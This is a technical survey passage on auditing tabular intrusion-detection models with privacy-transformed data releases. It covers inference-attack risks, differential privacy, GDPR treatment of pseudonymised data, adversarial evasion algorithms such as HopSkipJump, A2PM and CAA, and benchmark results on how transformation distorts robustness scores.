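
*A Comprehensive Survey of Synthetic Tabular Data Generation* (2025) defines an attribute inference attack as one in which someone who knows part of a person's record uses the released data to guess the rest. The class label may be the most sensitive attribute for the operator's customers, because it shows whether the operator recorded their machine as an attacker.

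A table can pass the uniqueness test and still reveal a machine's label. At one level, records C and F share the combination (5, 5), so an outsider cannot tell which row is whose. But both rows have the label "attack", so anyone who can place a machine in that group learns its label. The auditor needs the labels, so the operator cannot simply remove them.

Some guesses succeed because of a general pattern, not because the person's record is in the release. If nearly every machine with more than 40 refused connections a minute is an attacker, an outsider can apply that rule to machines that never appeared in the logs. The operator should therefore compare success on people in the release with success on similar people it left out. With 1,000 people in each group and success rates near 50%, the standard error of the difference is about 2.2 points, so a gap of five points could be partly chance.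 A much larger gap is good evidence that the release reveals individual records.

An outsider may also be able to infer a few people's sensitive attributes with certainty, which an average gap can obscure. The operator should therefore list every combination of values whose rows all have the same sensitive label. If an outsider could place someone in one of these combinations, the operator should merge it with others or remove it.

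### Why distance to the nearest record is a weak test

Many vendors of synthetic data use a simpler check, the distance from a record to the closest one in another table:

$$\mathrm{DCR}(x,\mathcal D)=\min_{x'\in\mathcal D} d(x,x').$$

*ReMIA* (2026) describes one version of this test, in which the owner counts how many original records are closer to a synthetic record than to any held-out record. If the synthetic and held-out tables are the same size and the synthetic table resembles a fresh sample, about half of the original records should be closer to a synthetic record. A higher share suggests that the synthetic table contains copies of original records.

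Distance combines all the columns, so it can hide a leak in one of them. Suppose there are 20 columns on a scale of 0 to 1. A synthetic row contains a customer's unique value in one column but differs from the customer's record by 0.3 in each of the other 19. The distance is 1.31. If the row also differed by 0.3 in the unique column, the distance would be 1.34. Copying the value that identifies the customer therefore barely changes the result of the check.

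*The DCR Delusion* (2025) found that synthetic versions of the Adult income data contained values that uniquely identified people, even though the rows with those values were far from the corresponding real records. More generally, the study found no clear relation between this distance and how well membership attacks worked.

Annamalai and colleagues compared the distance test with an attack that runs queries about the target record on the synthetic table. In 24 experiments, the query-based attack detected 16 broken privacy guarantees and the distance test only seven. In the nine cases that the distance test missed, it did about as well as guessing, while the query-based attack had an AUC of at least 0.95.

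For SPATA, a distance test would be meaningless unless the codes were first converted back. Record C is (28, 9) in the original table and (56, 54) in the two-level release. The original record closest to (56, 54) is D, at (60, 50), while C is 53 units away. The test would find no copies, although every released row corresponds to exactly one record.

Distance is still somewhat useful as one attack among several. Ward and colleagues found that it contributed more to their combined attacks than methods that performed better on their own. A small distance can therefore be a reason to stop a release, but a large one is not a reason to approve it.

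### Adding differential privacy to bins

Coarse bins protect people only against outsiders who lack certain knowledge, and the owner has to guess what that knowledge is. Differential privacy would limit how much each record can affect the release, whatever the outsider knows. The same limit would apply to anything the auditor later computes from the release.

To get that protection, the owner has to add noise to every quantity that depends on the original table or replace that quantity with a public value. In SPATA, these quantities include the minimum, maximum, mean and standard deviation at every level, the list of categories, and the counts of codes and combinations. The list of combinations that occur also needs protection, because a rare combination may come from a single record. Most importantly, the owner has to release noisy counts, or synthetic rows generated from them, instead of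 one converted row per record.

Adding noise to the bin edges would make them much less accurate. With 65 numerical columns and eight levels, each record affects the mean and standard deviation of 520 groups, which makes 1,040 quantities. If the operator divides a total $\varepsilon$ of 1 equally among them, each gets less than 0.001. For a group of 10,000 values with a known size and range, the average noise in the mean would be about 10% of the range. For a group of 1,000, it would be as large as the range, so the bin edges would be useless. More careful accounting can reduce the noise by a factor of several, but groups at the deeper levels are often much smaller than 1,000.

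The operator can avoid this by choosing fixed bin edges from public information, such as protocol limits. *Understanding the Impact of Data Domain Extraction on Synthetic Data Privacy* (2025) recommends trusted public ranges for the same reason, when they are available. Taking the range directly from the data is dangerous even if everything else is private. In *The Importance of Being Discrete* (2025), membership attacks on generators run at $\varepsilon=1$ were nearly perfect when the minimum and maximum came straight from the original table. The domain extraction study tested a worst case, a record outside the range of all the others, but intrusion detectors are meant to find extreme records.

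When the edges are fixed, only the counts need protection. If the operator releases a set of code counts for each class in each of 65 columns, at a total $\varepsilon$ of 1, the average noise is 65 records per count. This hardly affects a count of 5,000 benign records but overwhelms a count of 20 attacks. This release protects only single rows. To protect whole customers, the operator has to limit how many rows each one contributes, a step that Ponomareva and colleagues also include in their guide. With a limit of 100 rows per customer, the average noise grows to 6,500 records per count. Such a release could help the auditor write and debug attack code, but it would not provide accurate starting points near the decision boundary.

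Noise also creates a problem for the contract, under which the auditor was to set any random seed so that the operator couldn't try different versions. An auditor who knows the seed can recreate the noise and subtract it. Annamalai and colleagues found a related bug in one program, which removed all the randomness by reusing its seed. Instead of letting the auditor set the seed, the operator can choose a long secret number and give the auditor a cryptographic fingerprint of it. The auditor then supplies a second number, and the software combines the two to make the seed. Neither party can choose the noise, and the auditor cannot reproduce it. A third party can check the secret number later.

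### How repeated releases use up the guarantee

Privacy losses add up. If the operator makes several releases about the same people, with parameters $\varepsilon_1,\dots,\varepsilon_k$, the simplest guarantee for all of them together is

$$\varepsilon_{\text{total}}=\varepsilon_1+\varepsilon_2+\dots+\varepsilon_k .$$

Monthly releases at $\varepsilon=0.5$ add up to $\varepsilon=6$ over a year. One customer's data could then change the probability of a result by a factor of about 400, compared with 1.6 for a single release. Using new logs each month does not lower this total if the same customers appear in them. The noisy scores from the owner-run test also count towards it.

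The operator agreed to disclose trial versions of the transformed data to the auditor. If the transformation adds noise, however, the operator should disclose only the settings of each trial and withhold the outputs, because the auditor could average several outputs and remove much of the noise.

Without differential privacy, no single number measures how much repeated releases leak. If one release places a value between 25 and 29 and another, with different edges, places it between 28 and 32, the value must be 28 or 29. SPATA's edges move whenever the table changes, so monthly conversions that include the same record could narrow the range of that record's values in this way. The operator should therefore run the tests on each new release together with everything the auditor already has.

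### When the release is still personal data

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, applies to information about an identifiable person. Replacing values with codes does not settle whether a person is identifiable, and the answer can differ between the operator and the auditor.

The leading case, *EDPS v SRB*, also involved a transfer to an auditing firm. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), which handles failing EU banks, collected comments from shareholders and creditors of a Spanish bank and sent some of them to Deloitte in pseudonymised form, without direct identifiers. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions, ruled that the SRB should have told the commenters about the transfer. According to the press release on the CJEU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), pseudonymised data may not be personal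 data for a recipient that cannot identify the people. But the duty to inform people depends on what the original holder knew when it collected the data. An operator that wants to share its customers' data should therefore tell them about the auditor, even if the auditor could never identify them.

The Court of Justice sent the case back to a lower court, and the parties withdrew it in December 2025. LaCasse reports in *SRB pseudonymization case withdrawn from EU General Court* that the EDPS still regards the 2025 judgment as binding. The case arose under the privacy rules for EU institutions, but regulators have since used the judgment to interpret the GDPR. In its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), the European Data Protection Board accepts that the same data may be anonymous for one organisation but not for another.

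Mondaq's *Schrödinger's Data?* (2026) summarises the draft's three criteria. No combination of attributes should single out one person, and nobody should be able to link a record to other data about the same person or deduce specific and meaningful information about someone. Data that meet all three are anonymous. If they fail any, the owner has to look more closely at what each recipient could realistically do. Mondaq's *EDPB Guidelines On Anonymisation* (2026) adds that the likelihood of identification must be insignificant but need not be zero.

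A SPATA release with many unique combinations would fail the singling-out criterion. It would remain personal data for the operator, which has the original table and the bin edges. An independent auditor who has neither might be able to treat the release as anonymous, but only if they had no other realistic way to identify anyone.

The auditor's contract could remove that possibility. According to Mondaq's *Think your data is anonymous?* (2026), the draft treats a company that processes data on a client's instructions as if it had the client's ability to identify people. So if the auditor works on the operator's instructions, the release is personal data for the auditor too. If it works on the customer's instructions, the customer's knowledge presumably counts, and the customer may recognise its own employees' machines.

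Lawmakers have not settled the matter either. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed adding the recipient's point of view to the GDPR's definition of personal data. The EDPB and the EDPS objected in a joint opinion the following February, according to the National Law Review (2026). Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) reports that on 21 October 2026 the Council, which represents the member states, agreed to keep the current definition and add an Article 25a on pseudonymised data. Critics fear that the change would still exclude many pseudonyms from the law, according to The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* (2026). The European Parliament had not yet adopted a position, so the existing definition still applies. The operator should treat a row-by-row SPATA release as personal data, so it needs a legal basis for sending the release and must protect it afterwards.

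## Attacking the model with transformed data

If a release passes the privacy tests, the auditor can start looking for failures in the model. The toy detector has two whole-number features and a budget of three connections, so each record has only 24 possible changes, and the auditor could try them all. With 65 such features, about the number of numerical columns in CICIDS, each record would have about 375,000 possible changes, over nine times the query limit in the operator's specification. An attack algorithm looks for the few changes that alter the model's prediction without trying all the others.

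Much of the research on attacking tabular models uses three algorithms. HopSkipJump needs only the model's predicted labels, A2PM also learns from labelled records, and CAA uses the model's internals and a written list of the rules the table's data must follow. Vitorino and colleagues used HopSkipJump and A2PM together to test SPATA.

### HopSkipJump

*HopSkipJumpAttack* (2019) introduced this method for image classifiers, but the method can attack any model that returns a label. It starts from a record that the model already labels the way the attacker wants and moves that record as close as possible to the record under test.

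Suppose the auditor attacks record C, which has 28 opened and 9 refused connections, and starts from the benign record B, which has 24 opened and 3 refused. Each round of the attack has three steps.

1. The attack runs a binary search on the line between B and C. It queries the midpoint, keeps the half in which the verdict changes, and repeats. The search ends near (26.6, 6.9), just on the benign side of the decision boundary. That point is 3.6 connections from C in total, which is over the budget.
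2. The attack makes many small random changes to this point and notes the verdict on each. The changes that keep the verdict benign show, on average, which way leads away from the boundary.
3. The attack takes a step in that direction, halving the step until the detector labels the new point benign. The next round searches from there back towards C.

For the second step, let $\phi$ be 1 when the model labels a point benign and −1 when it reports an attack. The attack draws $B$ random directions $u_b$ of length one, tries each at a small distance $\delta$ from the current point $x_t$, and calculates

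$$\hat g=\frac{1}{B-1}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\big(\phi(x_t+\delta u_b)-\bar\phi\big)\,u_b ,$$

where $\bar\phi$ is the average answer. For the toy detector, $\hat g$ points towards fewer connections of both kinds, with about twice as much weight on opened ones. Over several rounds the attack settles near (26, 8), the point on the boundary closest to C in a straight line. The sum there is exactly 60, so the detector labels it benign, and the total change is three connections. The auditor has found a failure within the budget without seeing the detector's formula.

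Nearly all the queries are used to test the random changes. The original study used 100 random changes in the first round and increased the number in proportion to the square root of the round number. Ten rounds take about 2,200 queries and seventy take about 39,500, not counting the binary searches. The operator's specification sets two query limits, 2,500 and 40,000, which allow roughly ten and seventy rounds.

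More rounds bring the altered input closer to the original. On ImageNet photographs, when any wrong label counted as success, the median distance fell from 9.75 after 1,000 queries to 0.84 after 20,000. When the attack had to reach one particular label, the distance fell from 71.99 to 10.95. These targeted attacks started from an arbitrary image with the desired label and, according to the study, can get stuck after a bad start. An auditor should therefore try several benign starting records for each attack record.

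Tables cause some problems that photographs do not. If the features are whole numbers, a very small change rounds back to the same record. A tree-based model gives the same answer everywhere between two neighbouring split values, so many of the random changes reveal nothing. The binary search also assumes that the same query always gets the same answer. When the 2019 study attacked a defence that adds randomness to the model, the search became unstable and needed a looser stopping rule. *PopSkipJump* (2021) adapts the method to classifiers with random outputs. An operator that picked a random value from each bin when converting the auditor's codes would create the same problem.

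### A2PM

HopSkipJump does not account for the table's rules. For record F, it would move toward (19.6, 20.8), where refusals outnumber connections. Rounding gives (20, 21), which is still impossible and has a sum of 61, so the detector reports an attack again.

Vitorino, Oliveira and Praça (2022), in *Adaptative Perturbation Patterns*, designed A2PM to keep altered records realistic. For each class, the method records the smallest value $m$ and largest value $M$ of each numerical feature, and the combinations of categories that occur. It then changes a number by a random fraction of its range,

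$$x'=x\pm\varepsilon\,(M-m),$$

and stops at $m$ or $M$ if the result would go past them. By default, $\varepsilon$ is between 0.1 and 0.3 (it has nothing to do with the $\varepsilon$ of differential privacy). For categories, A2PM swaps in another combination from the same class. The user can lock features, in which case the method only uses combinations that match their current values. After each round, it queries the model and continues with the records that have not yet fooled it.

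The method has no perturbation budget of its own. The toy attack records have between 20 and 60 opened connections, so a default change is between 4 and 12 connections, and a single such change exceeds the budget. To stay within it, the auditor would have to keep $\varepsilon$ at or below 0.075. The range also depends heavily on extreme records. Without record D, the number of opened connections would range from 20 to 28, and a default change would be between 0.8 and 2.4 connections.

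On enterprise network traffic from CIC-IDS2017, a neural network and a random forest both detected over 99% of attack records before the test. One round of A2PM lowered their scores by about 15% and 33% respectively, and after 50 rounds both scores were very low. On IoT-23, the random forest levelled off at about 86%, while the neural network fell below 50% only at round 43. A2PM needs far fewer queries than HopSkipJump because each round uses about one query per record. *An Adversarial Robustness Benchmark for Enterprise Network Intrusion Detection* (2024) limited it to 15 rounds.

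The study checked realism by examining individual records. In one denial-of-service record from IoT-23, A2PM replaced the connection's state and history with another pair found in real attacks of that type. Two methods designed for images gave the same record two connection states at once.

Even so, A2PM can break rules that link numerical features. The study's main example is a slow denial-of-service attack. If its times are in microseconds, the original values are consistent. The flow lasts 109 seconds at 0.0825 packets per second, which makes nine packets, and the average gap of 13.6 seconds also implies nine. In the altered record, the duration and packet rate imply about five packets, but the duration and average gap imply about seven, so no real flow has these values. A2PM changed each number within its own range and had no rule to connect them.

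### CAA

The benchmark *TabularBench* uses an attack called CAA, which runs a fast method first and a slow one on whatever is left. The fast method, CAPGD, follows the model's gradient. Djilani and colleagues describe how it handles validity constraints. CAPGD turns each rule into a penalty that grows as a record breaks it. "Refused is never more than opened", for example, can become $\max(0,\ \text{refused}-\text{opened})$. In outline, each step is

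$$x^{(t+1)}=R_\Omega\Big(x^{(t)}+\eta^{(t)}\,\nabla_x\big[\text{error}(x^{(t)})-\textstyle\sum_i \text{penalty}_i(x^{(t)})\big]\Big),$$

where the attack adjusts the step size $\eta^{(t)}$ as it goes, and $R_\Omega$ repairs the record so that it satisfies the rules. The attack also pulls the record back whenever it goes over the budget.

The slow method, MOEVA, is a genetic algorithm, so it does not need a gradient. It keeps a population of altered copies of a record, combines and mutates them, and selects those that do best on three goals: a larger model error, a smaller change to the record and fewer broken rules.

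CAA runs MOEVA only on records for which the gradient attack found no valid adversarial example. In an example from Simonetto and colleagues, an older gradient method succeeded on 17.3% of records, CAPGD on a further 15.1%, and MOEVA on another 65.5%. An auditor who used only the gradient attacks would have missed two-thirds of the failures. Running the gradient attacks first still reduced the total computation by a factor of up to five.

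More gradient steps would not have made up the difference. In *Constrained Adaptive Attack* (2024), the TabTransformer network scored 11.4% on phishing addresses after five CAPGD steps, 8.4% after 20 and 8.3% after 100. Extra computing time is better used for the search, which kept finding failures on the botnet data up to 40,000 calls.

| Attack | What it needs from the model | What it needs from the release | Queries per record |
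|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | Predicted labels | Attack records to start from, benign records to search from, a scale for measuring distance | Thousands |
| A2PM | Predicted labels | Labelled records, with the ranges and category combinations of each class | Up to 15 or 50 in the studies above |
| CAA | Gradients, then class scores | Starting records, feature scales, a written list of rules and changeable features | Few gradient steps, then up to tens of thousands of calls |

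HopSkipJump and A2PM therefore suit a query test. With labels alone, MOEVA cannot measure whether a failed change brought the record closer to the boundary. CAA suits an owner-run test, where the attack code runs alongside the model. If the detector is tree-based, CAA's gradient stage does not apply and only its search can be used.

### Validity constraints and computed features

The A2PM study points out that a record can be possible on a network and still be useless to the attacker. The slow denial-of-service attack it considers works by keeping connections open. An altered record with the flag that closes them no longer represents that attack, and both image methods set such a flag.

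The owner can write down the rules it knows, and software can look for others in the data. CaFA, an attack described in *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026), mines the table for combinations of values that never occur together, treats them as forbidden, and uses a logic solver to check and repair its adversarial examples. On a coarse release, this may produce the wrong rules. A combination of codes may be missing by chance, and at one level the toy combination (5, 5) includes both possible records and impossible ones, such as 22 opened and 24 refused. The owner should therefore supply the rules that link features.

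Features that the owner computes from others need separate treatment. In the Lending Club loan data, the monthly instalment follows from the amount $L$, the monthly interest rate $r$ and the number of months $n$:

$$\text{instalment}=\frac{L\,r(1+r)^n}{(1+r)^n-1}.$$

A loan of 10,000 at 1% a month over 36 months has an instalment of about 332. If an attack lowers the amount to 9,500, the instalment has to fall to about 316. An attack that changes the amount and the instalment separately will almost never produce a matching pair.

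Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *FraudBench*, measured how much it matters when an attack applies such rules. They attacked the same neural networks in several ways with the same budget and counted the valid records that changed a network's prediction. The figures are averages over three runs.

| How the attack treats the rules | Loans | Online payments | Simulated card payments |
|---|---|---|---|
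| Ignores them, and the tester discards invalid records at the end | 3.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Repairs the main rules after every step | 2,071.0 | 93.7 | 17.0 |
| Repairs them and changes only features that an attacker controls | 2,832.3 | 4.3 | 13.0 |

On the loan data, a tester who discarded invalid records at the end would have found almost no valid attacks against a model that had thousands. Restricting the attacker to columns that a borrower can edit increased the number of valid attacks, as the last row shows. The attack changed about 2,830 predictions with or without the restriction, but 27% of the altered records still broke a rule when the attacker could change every column, and none did under the restriction. On the online payments, the same restriction removed nearly all the valid attacks, presumably because the model relied on columns outside the attacker's control.

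The auditor should therefore change only basic features, and the owner should recalculate the computed ones before each query. Suppose the operator's detector also used the share of refused connections. Cutting record C from 28 opened connections to 25 would raise that share from 32% to 36%, which might push the verdict back towards "attack". The auditor would miss this effect if the share were left at 32%.

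### An intrusion detector under five attacks

In *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026) present AURORA, an open-source tool that runs several attacks on a model and combines the results into a score from 0 to 100. They tried it on an intrusion detector built with CatBoost, a method that combines many decision trees. The detector used four features of each traffic flow: bytes sent, longest gap between packets, protocol and connection state. It correctly classified 99.3% of the 1,000 real records they drew for the test.

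AURORA includes five attacks, but one needs gradients, which CatBoost does not provide. Silva and colleagues used the other four, which were A2PM, HopSkipJump, the older Boundary Attack, and ZOO, which estimates gradients from queries. They ran each one untargeted, trying to change the prediction for any of the 1,000 records, and targeted, trying to make the 737 attack records look benign. They also ran all but A2PM with and without a repair that rounded values that should be whole numbers and left exactly one active value for each categorical feature.

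| Attack | Predictions changed, untargeted | Attack records labelled benign, targeted | Targeted result after AURORA's discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2PM | 89.2% | 84.53% | 84.53% |
| HopSkipJump, repaired | 42.9% | 48.3% | 48.3% |
| Boundary Attack, repaired | 9.4% | 12.21% | 12.21% |
| HopSkipJump, unrepaired | 81.8% | 100% | 0.14% |
| Boundary Attack, unrepaired | 68.8% | 100% | 0.14% |
| ZOO, repaired or not | 0% | none | none |

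The 100% success rate of the unrepaired attacks means very little, because a targeted HopSkipJump attack starts from a record that the model already labels benign. It can hardly fail unless something limits how far the altered record can be from the original. Some altered records had values as high as 247,739 in the columns that mark a connection's state, which should contain only zeros and ones.

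AURORA discounts results like these by distance. It calculates a typical distance $D$ between the original and altered records and compares it with a threshold $T$, made up of two points per categorical feature plus the medians of the scaled numerical features. Results within the threshold count in full. When $D$ is more than twice $T$, AURORA multiplies the success rate by

$$\frac{T}{20\,(D-1.5\,T)} .$$

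For the unrepaired targeted HopSkipJump, $D$ was 145.6 and $T$ was 4.02. The factor is therefore 0.0014, which reduces 100% to 0.14%.

The final score subtracts the average of three figures from 100: the discounted share of attack records that the model labels benign, the discounted share of changed predictions, and the relative drop in accuracy. The worst-case score uses the highest value of each. With A2PM and the repaired attacks, A2PM supplied all three:

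$$100-\frac{84.53+89.20+88.62}{3}\approx 13 .$$

The same detector, tested on the same records, scored 13 in the worst case and 65 when averaged over all the methods. AURORA's scale rates 13 as "not robust" and 65 as "robust". The average is so much higher partly because it includes ZOO, which never produced an adversarial example and so counts as evidence of robustness. Without ZOO, the average would be about 54. An intruder needs only one method that works, so the worst-case score is the one to report.

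With the unrepaired attacks alone, the worst-case score was 73:

$$100-\frac{0.14+0.12+81.07}{3}\approx 73 .$$

This does not show that the detector can withstand realistic attacks. The first two figures are close to zero because the attacks produced impossible records. The third comes from equally impossible records, but AURORA does not discount the drop in accuracy. If it did, the score would be nearly 100. Silva and colleagues present the result as a warning that the wrong attacks can make a model look safe.

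The score of 13 also needs caution. A2PM's median distance of about 2 suggests that the typical altered record had a different protocol or connection state, and the repaired HopSkipJump's median of 4 suggests that both had changed. AURORA's threshold allows these changes without penalty, and the description of the test mentions no locked features, whereas the original A2PM study locked the protocol. A network engineer would need to judge whether an intruder could switch protocols and still carry out the same attack. The repaired HopSkipJump result may also understate the danger, because AURORA repaired the records only after the attack had finished. The loan results in *FraudBench* show how many valid attacks a late check can miss.

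An outside auditor could not have run this test from a release alone, because A2PM learned its ranges and combinations from 1,000 real, labelled records in original units. SPATA codes would have given A2PM the combinations of categories but not the numerical ranges. AURORA is better suited to a test that the operator runs on its own records.

### Working from a release

In a query test, the auditor has codes and the owner has the bin edges, so the two have to share the work. SPATA does not provide this step yet. Vitorino and colleagues suggest using codes and the model's predictions to generate adversarial examples, but leave it to future work. The procedure for the operator's detector could be as follows.

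1. The auditor picks attack records at random from the release and asks for the deployed model's verdict on each one unaltered. Records that the model already misses count as failures and need no attack.
2. The auditor changes one or more codes, using only codes that occur in that column and only columns that an intruder controls. The auditor keeps the codes of each column in order and moves along this list.
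3. The owner converts the result to original units. Within each bin, it picks the value closest to the starting record that satisfies the rules, then recalculates any computed features.
4. The owner checks the validity constraints and the budget in original units. If the record fails either check, the owner rejects it and gives the reason.
5. The deployed model classifies the records that pass.
6. Both sides record the starting row, the old and new codes, the total change, the verdict and the running number of queries. The owner also keeps the converted record, so that a third party can check it later.

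A log for the toy table at two levels might look like this. Only the owner's copy would include the middle column.

| Start | Codes requested | Record after conversion | Total change | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | (55, 54) | 25 opened, 9 refused | 3 | Model says benign: evasion |
| C | (54, 54) | 23 opened, 9 refused | 5 | Over budget, rejected |
| D | (56, 75) | None: at most 28 opened but 50 refused | – | Breaks a rule, rejected |
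| E | none | 20 opened, 15 refused | 0 | Missed before any attack |
| F | (46, 56) | 20 opened, 20 refused | 4 | Over budget, rejected |

HopSkipJump needs adapting to follow this procedure. Its binary search should use the middle code in the ordered list instead of the average of two code numbers, and its random changes should be moves of a few places along the list. A2PM's combinations work on codes as they are, but its numerical changes must also become moves along the list.

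The release leaves gaps that the auditor cannot test. An opened count of 21 lies between the ranges of codes 46 and 54, so no code in the toy release represents it. Such gaps would be smaller in a full month of logs. The auditor should still report how many moves the owner rejected and how many starting records had no permitted move, since a record that survived because the auditor could not request a suitable change is not evidence of robustness.

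The owner's answers also reveal information. The auditor learns from the first two rows of the log that code 55 includes a count within three connections of record C's and that code 54 does not. Thousands of such answers could narrow down the bin edges, so the owner should include the answers when it tests what the release reveals.

When synthetic records are in original units, the auditor can skip the conversion and keep each value within the range the owner considers plausible. Because the generator also produced the labels, the auditor should set aside any synthetic record labeled "attack" that the model classifies as benign before the auditor changes it, instead of counting it as a failure.

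### What goes wrong with distances between codes

Most attack programs have a setting for the largest permitted distance, and an auditor could easily apply it to the codes by mistake. Because the gaps between codes are uneven, the program can then report a false success. For example, a limit of three code units lets record C move from code 56 to code 54. The detector then labels the record benign, but the opened count has fallen by five connections, from 28 to 23.

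The same limit can also cause the program to miss a real failure. A new attack record with 22 opened and 17 refused connections, converted with the same bin edges, has a sum of 61, so the detector reports it. Opening two fewer connections lowers the sum to 57, which is a valid evasion within the budget. But the opened code drops from 54 to 46, a change of eight units, so the program never tries it.

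Deeper codes make the distortion worse. Consider a column with values spread evenly from 0 to 200,000, encoded at eight levels. Neighbouring values on either side of a first-level edge can have the codes 47777777 and 53333333, which differ by over 5.5 million. Inside one second-level bin, two values can be more than 16,000 apart while their codes, 55333333 and 55777777, differ by less than 450,000. A limit of one million code units would therefore rule out the small change and allow the large one. Rescaling the codes to between 0 and 1 would not help, because it shrinks every gap in the same proportion.

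Restricting how many places a value can move along the ordered list of codes would not reliably limit the size of the change either, because moving one place can be a small or a large change.

### Benchmark results

In the main benchmarks, a model's results depend heavily on the attack. *TabularBench* compared attacks that ignore the validity constraints with attacks that respect them. It found no relation between robustness to the two kinds of attack in networks with ordinary training. In networks trained on both adversarial examples and extra synthetic data, the two were related in three of the five designs. A good result against an unconstrained attack is therefore weak evidence that a detector with ordinary training will withstand a constrained one.

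In the same benchmark, every model in the malware task withstood the attacks, even without special training. That dataset has 24,222 features, and each constraint involves most of them, so the constraints may leave an attacker few ways to alter the data, a protection that other detectors may lack.

*TabAttackBench* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) tested five gradient-based attacks on four models and eleven datasets. On electricity-market data, almost all the attacks succeeded nearly every time. On the Adult income and COMPAS reoffending data, attacks that limit the largest change to any one feature did better than those that minimise the overall distance. The two transformer networks needed larger changes before they failed, particularly on the income data. These comparisons are more useful than the highest success rates, because the largest permitted change let an attack move a numerical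 feature across its entire range.

*FraudBench* found that the ranking of models can depend on whether the tester counts invalid records. On the online payments data, a neural network ranked first and XGBoost last when all altered records counted, and the order reversed when the tester discarded invalid ones. Neither ranking is reliable, because the comparison did not include an attack designed to produce only valid records.

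Some attacks that appear successful do little better than random noise. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) compared attacks on three tabular models with random noise of the same size. For one of them, TabICL, the attack's advantage on CIC-IDS2017 largely disappeared at high budgets, where noise fooled the model almost as often. On N-BaIoT, a dataset of traffic from internet-connected devices, the advantage grew with the budget. Both results matter to a model's owner, but they are different problems, because a model that random noise can fool may also make mistakes when nobody is attacking it.

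### Reporting success, distance and queries together

A success rate means little without the distance and the number of queries behind it. *HopSkipJumpAttack* therefore fixed a query limit and plotted the success rate at each distance. It also links the success rate to the attacked score:

$$\text{attacked score}=\text{clean score}\times(1-\text{success rate}).$$

This works if the success rate covers only records that the model classified correctly before the attack.

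The operator's auditor could report results in the same way. The table below uses invented figures for a detector with many features. The detector flags 380 of the sample's 400 attack records before any change.

| Query limit per record | Evasions within 1 connection | Within 2 | Within 3 | Random changes, within 3 | Still flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 4 | 11 | 19 | 6 | 361 of 400 (90.3%) |
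| 40,000 | 7 | 22 | 38 | 12 | 342 of 400 (85.5%) |

With a pass threshold of 90%, this detector would pass at the lower limit and fail at the higher one. Every evasion in the table is a valid record, and each column includes the evasions in the columns to its left. The random changes use the same budget and number of queries as the attack. Matching these matters because random changes also succeed given enough tries. For toy record C, only two of the 24 possible changes evade the detector, but thirty random tries would find at least one of them about 93% of the time.

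Zeng and colleagues recommend also reporting how many altered records were valid, and what share of the changed predictions came from valid ones. If that share is low, the attack was probably bad at producing valid records, and the auditor should use a better one before drawing conclusions about the model. Zeng and colleagues measure performance by the area under the precision–recall curve, which shows how well a model ranks rare fraud cases above ordinary ones. An auditor who receives only verdicts cannot calculate this area and has to use recall.

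An auditor also needs more than one measure of distance. He and colleagues measure the overall distance, the number of changed features, how unusual the altered record is given the links between columns, and the total change in standard deviations. For record C's evasion, the auditor would report a change of three connections in one feature, or 0.2 standard deviations. None of these measures shows whether a record obeys the rules, so the auditor has to report validity separately. AURORA's published results include running times, which are useful for planning a test, but no query counts, so they do not show how many verdicts an intruder would have to collect.

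## Measuring the error the transformation introduces

When an auditor attacks a model with a transformed release, the result depends partly on the model and partly on the transformation. The owner can estimate the transformation's effect by running the same test on the original table and comparing the scores. The **clean gap** is the clean score on the release minus the clean score on the original table. The **attacked gap** is the same difference for attacked scores. A positive attacked gap means the audit overstates the model's robustness.

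### The SPATA experiment

Vitorino and colleagues produced the figures for both gaps on two intrusion-detection datasets, CICIDS and IoT23. They split each dataset at random into 70% training and 30% test rows, with the same class proportions in both parts. On each dataset they trained XGBoost, LightGBM (which also combines many decision trees) and a neural network, once on the original data and once on the SPATA version. They attacked all 12 models with HopSkipJump and A2PM, changing only the records of network attacks to try to make the models label them benign.

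The table shows the macro F1 scores as percentages, with the gaps calculated from them.

| Dataset and model | Clean, original | Clean, SPATA | Clean gap | Attacked, original | Attacked, SPATA | Attacked gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CICIDS, XGBoost | 99.92 | 99.92 | 0.00 | 34.03 | 30.94 | −3.09 |
| CICIDS, LightGBM | 99.91 | 99.91 | 0.00 | 35.62 | 31.58 | −4.04 |
| CICIDS, neural network | 92.61 | 98.59 | +5.98 | 53.74 | 74.07 | +20.33 |
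| IoT23, XGBoost | 92.05 | 91.69 | −0.36 | 36.13 | 45.73 | +9.60 |
| IoT23, LightGBM | 92.03 | 91.96 | −0.07 | 41.75 | 43.74 | +1.99 |
| IoT23, neural network | 82.63 | 78.34 | −4.29 | 33.95 | 26.68 | −7.27 |

The clean gap averages 1.8 points in absolute value and the attacked gap 7.7. The signed averages are smaller, at 0.2 and 2.9 points, because positive and negative errors partly cancel. An auditor usually has one model to judge, so the absolute averages are the relevant ones.

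A close match on clean data did not guarantee one under attack. The four tree models had gaps of 0.36 points or less on clean data, but their gaps under attack averaged 4.7 points. The gaps under attack went in different directions, down on CICIDS and up on IoT23, so an auditor could not correct for them with a fixed adjustment.

The neural network on CICIDS looked 20 points more robust after conversion. If a contract required a macro F1 of at least 60% under attack, the network trained on the SPATA version would pass even though the one trained on the original data would fail. Of the two tree models on IoT23, LightGBM was 5.6 points more robust than XGBoost on the original data but 2.0 points less robust on the converted data. A customer using the released data to choose between them would have picked XGBoost, the weaker model on the original data.

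Vitorino and colleagues describe the robustness of the CICIDS tree models as equivalent and that of the IoT23 models as relatively similar. The IoT23 description is fair for LightGBM but hard to accept for XGBoost, whose score under attack rose by more than a quarter.

### Why accuracy hides part of the gap

Vitorino and colleagues also report accuracy, which makes the CICIDS results look much better. Under attack, XGBoost's accuracy was 84.29% on the original data and 84.11% on the converted data, a difference of 0.18 points, while its macro F1 differed by 3.09 points.

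Accuracy stays high because the attacks do not alter benign records. Suppose a test set has 1,000 records, with 800 benign and the rest divided equally among four types of attack. If a detector classifies every record correctly at first but misses every attack record once it is altered, its accuracy is still 80%. Its macro F1 drops to about 18% because four of the five classes score zero.

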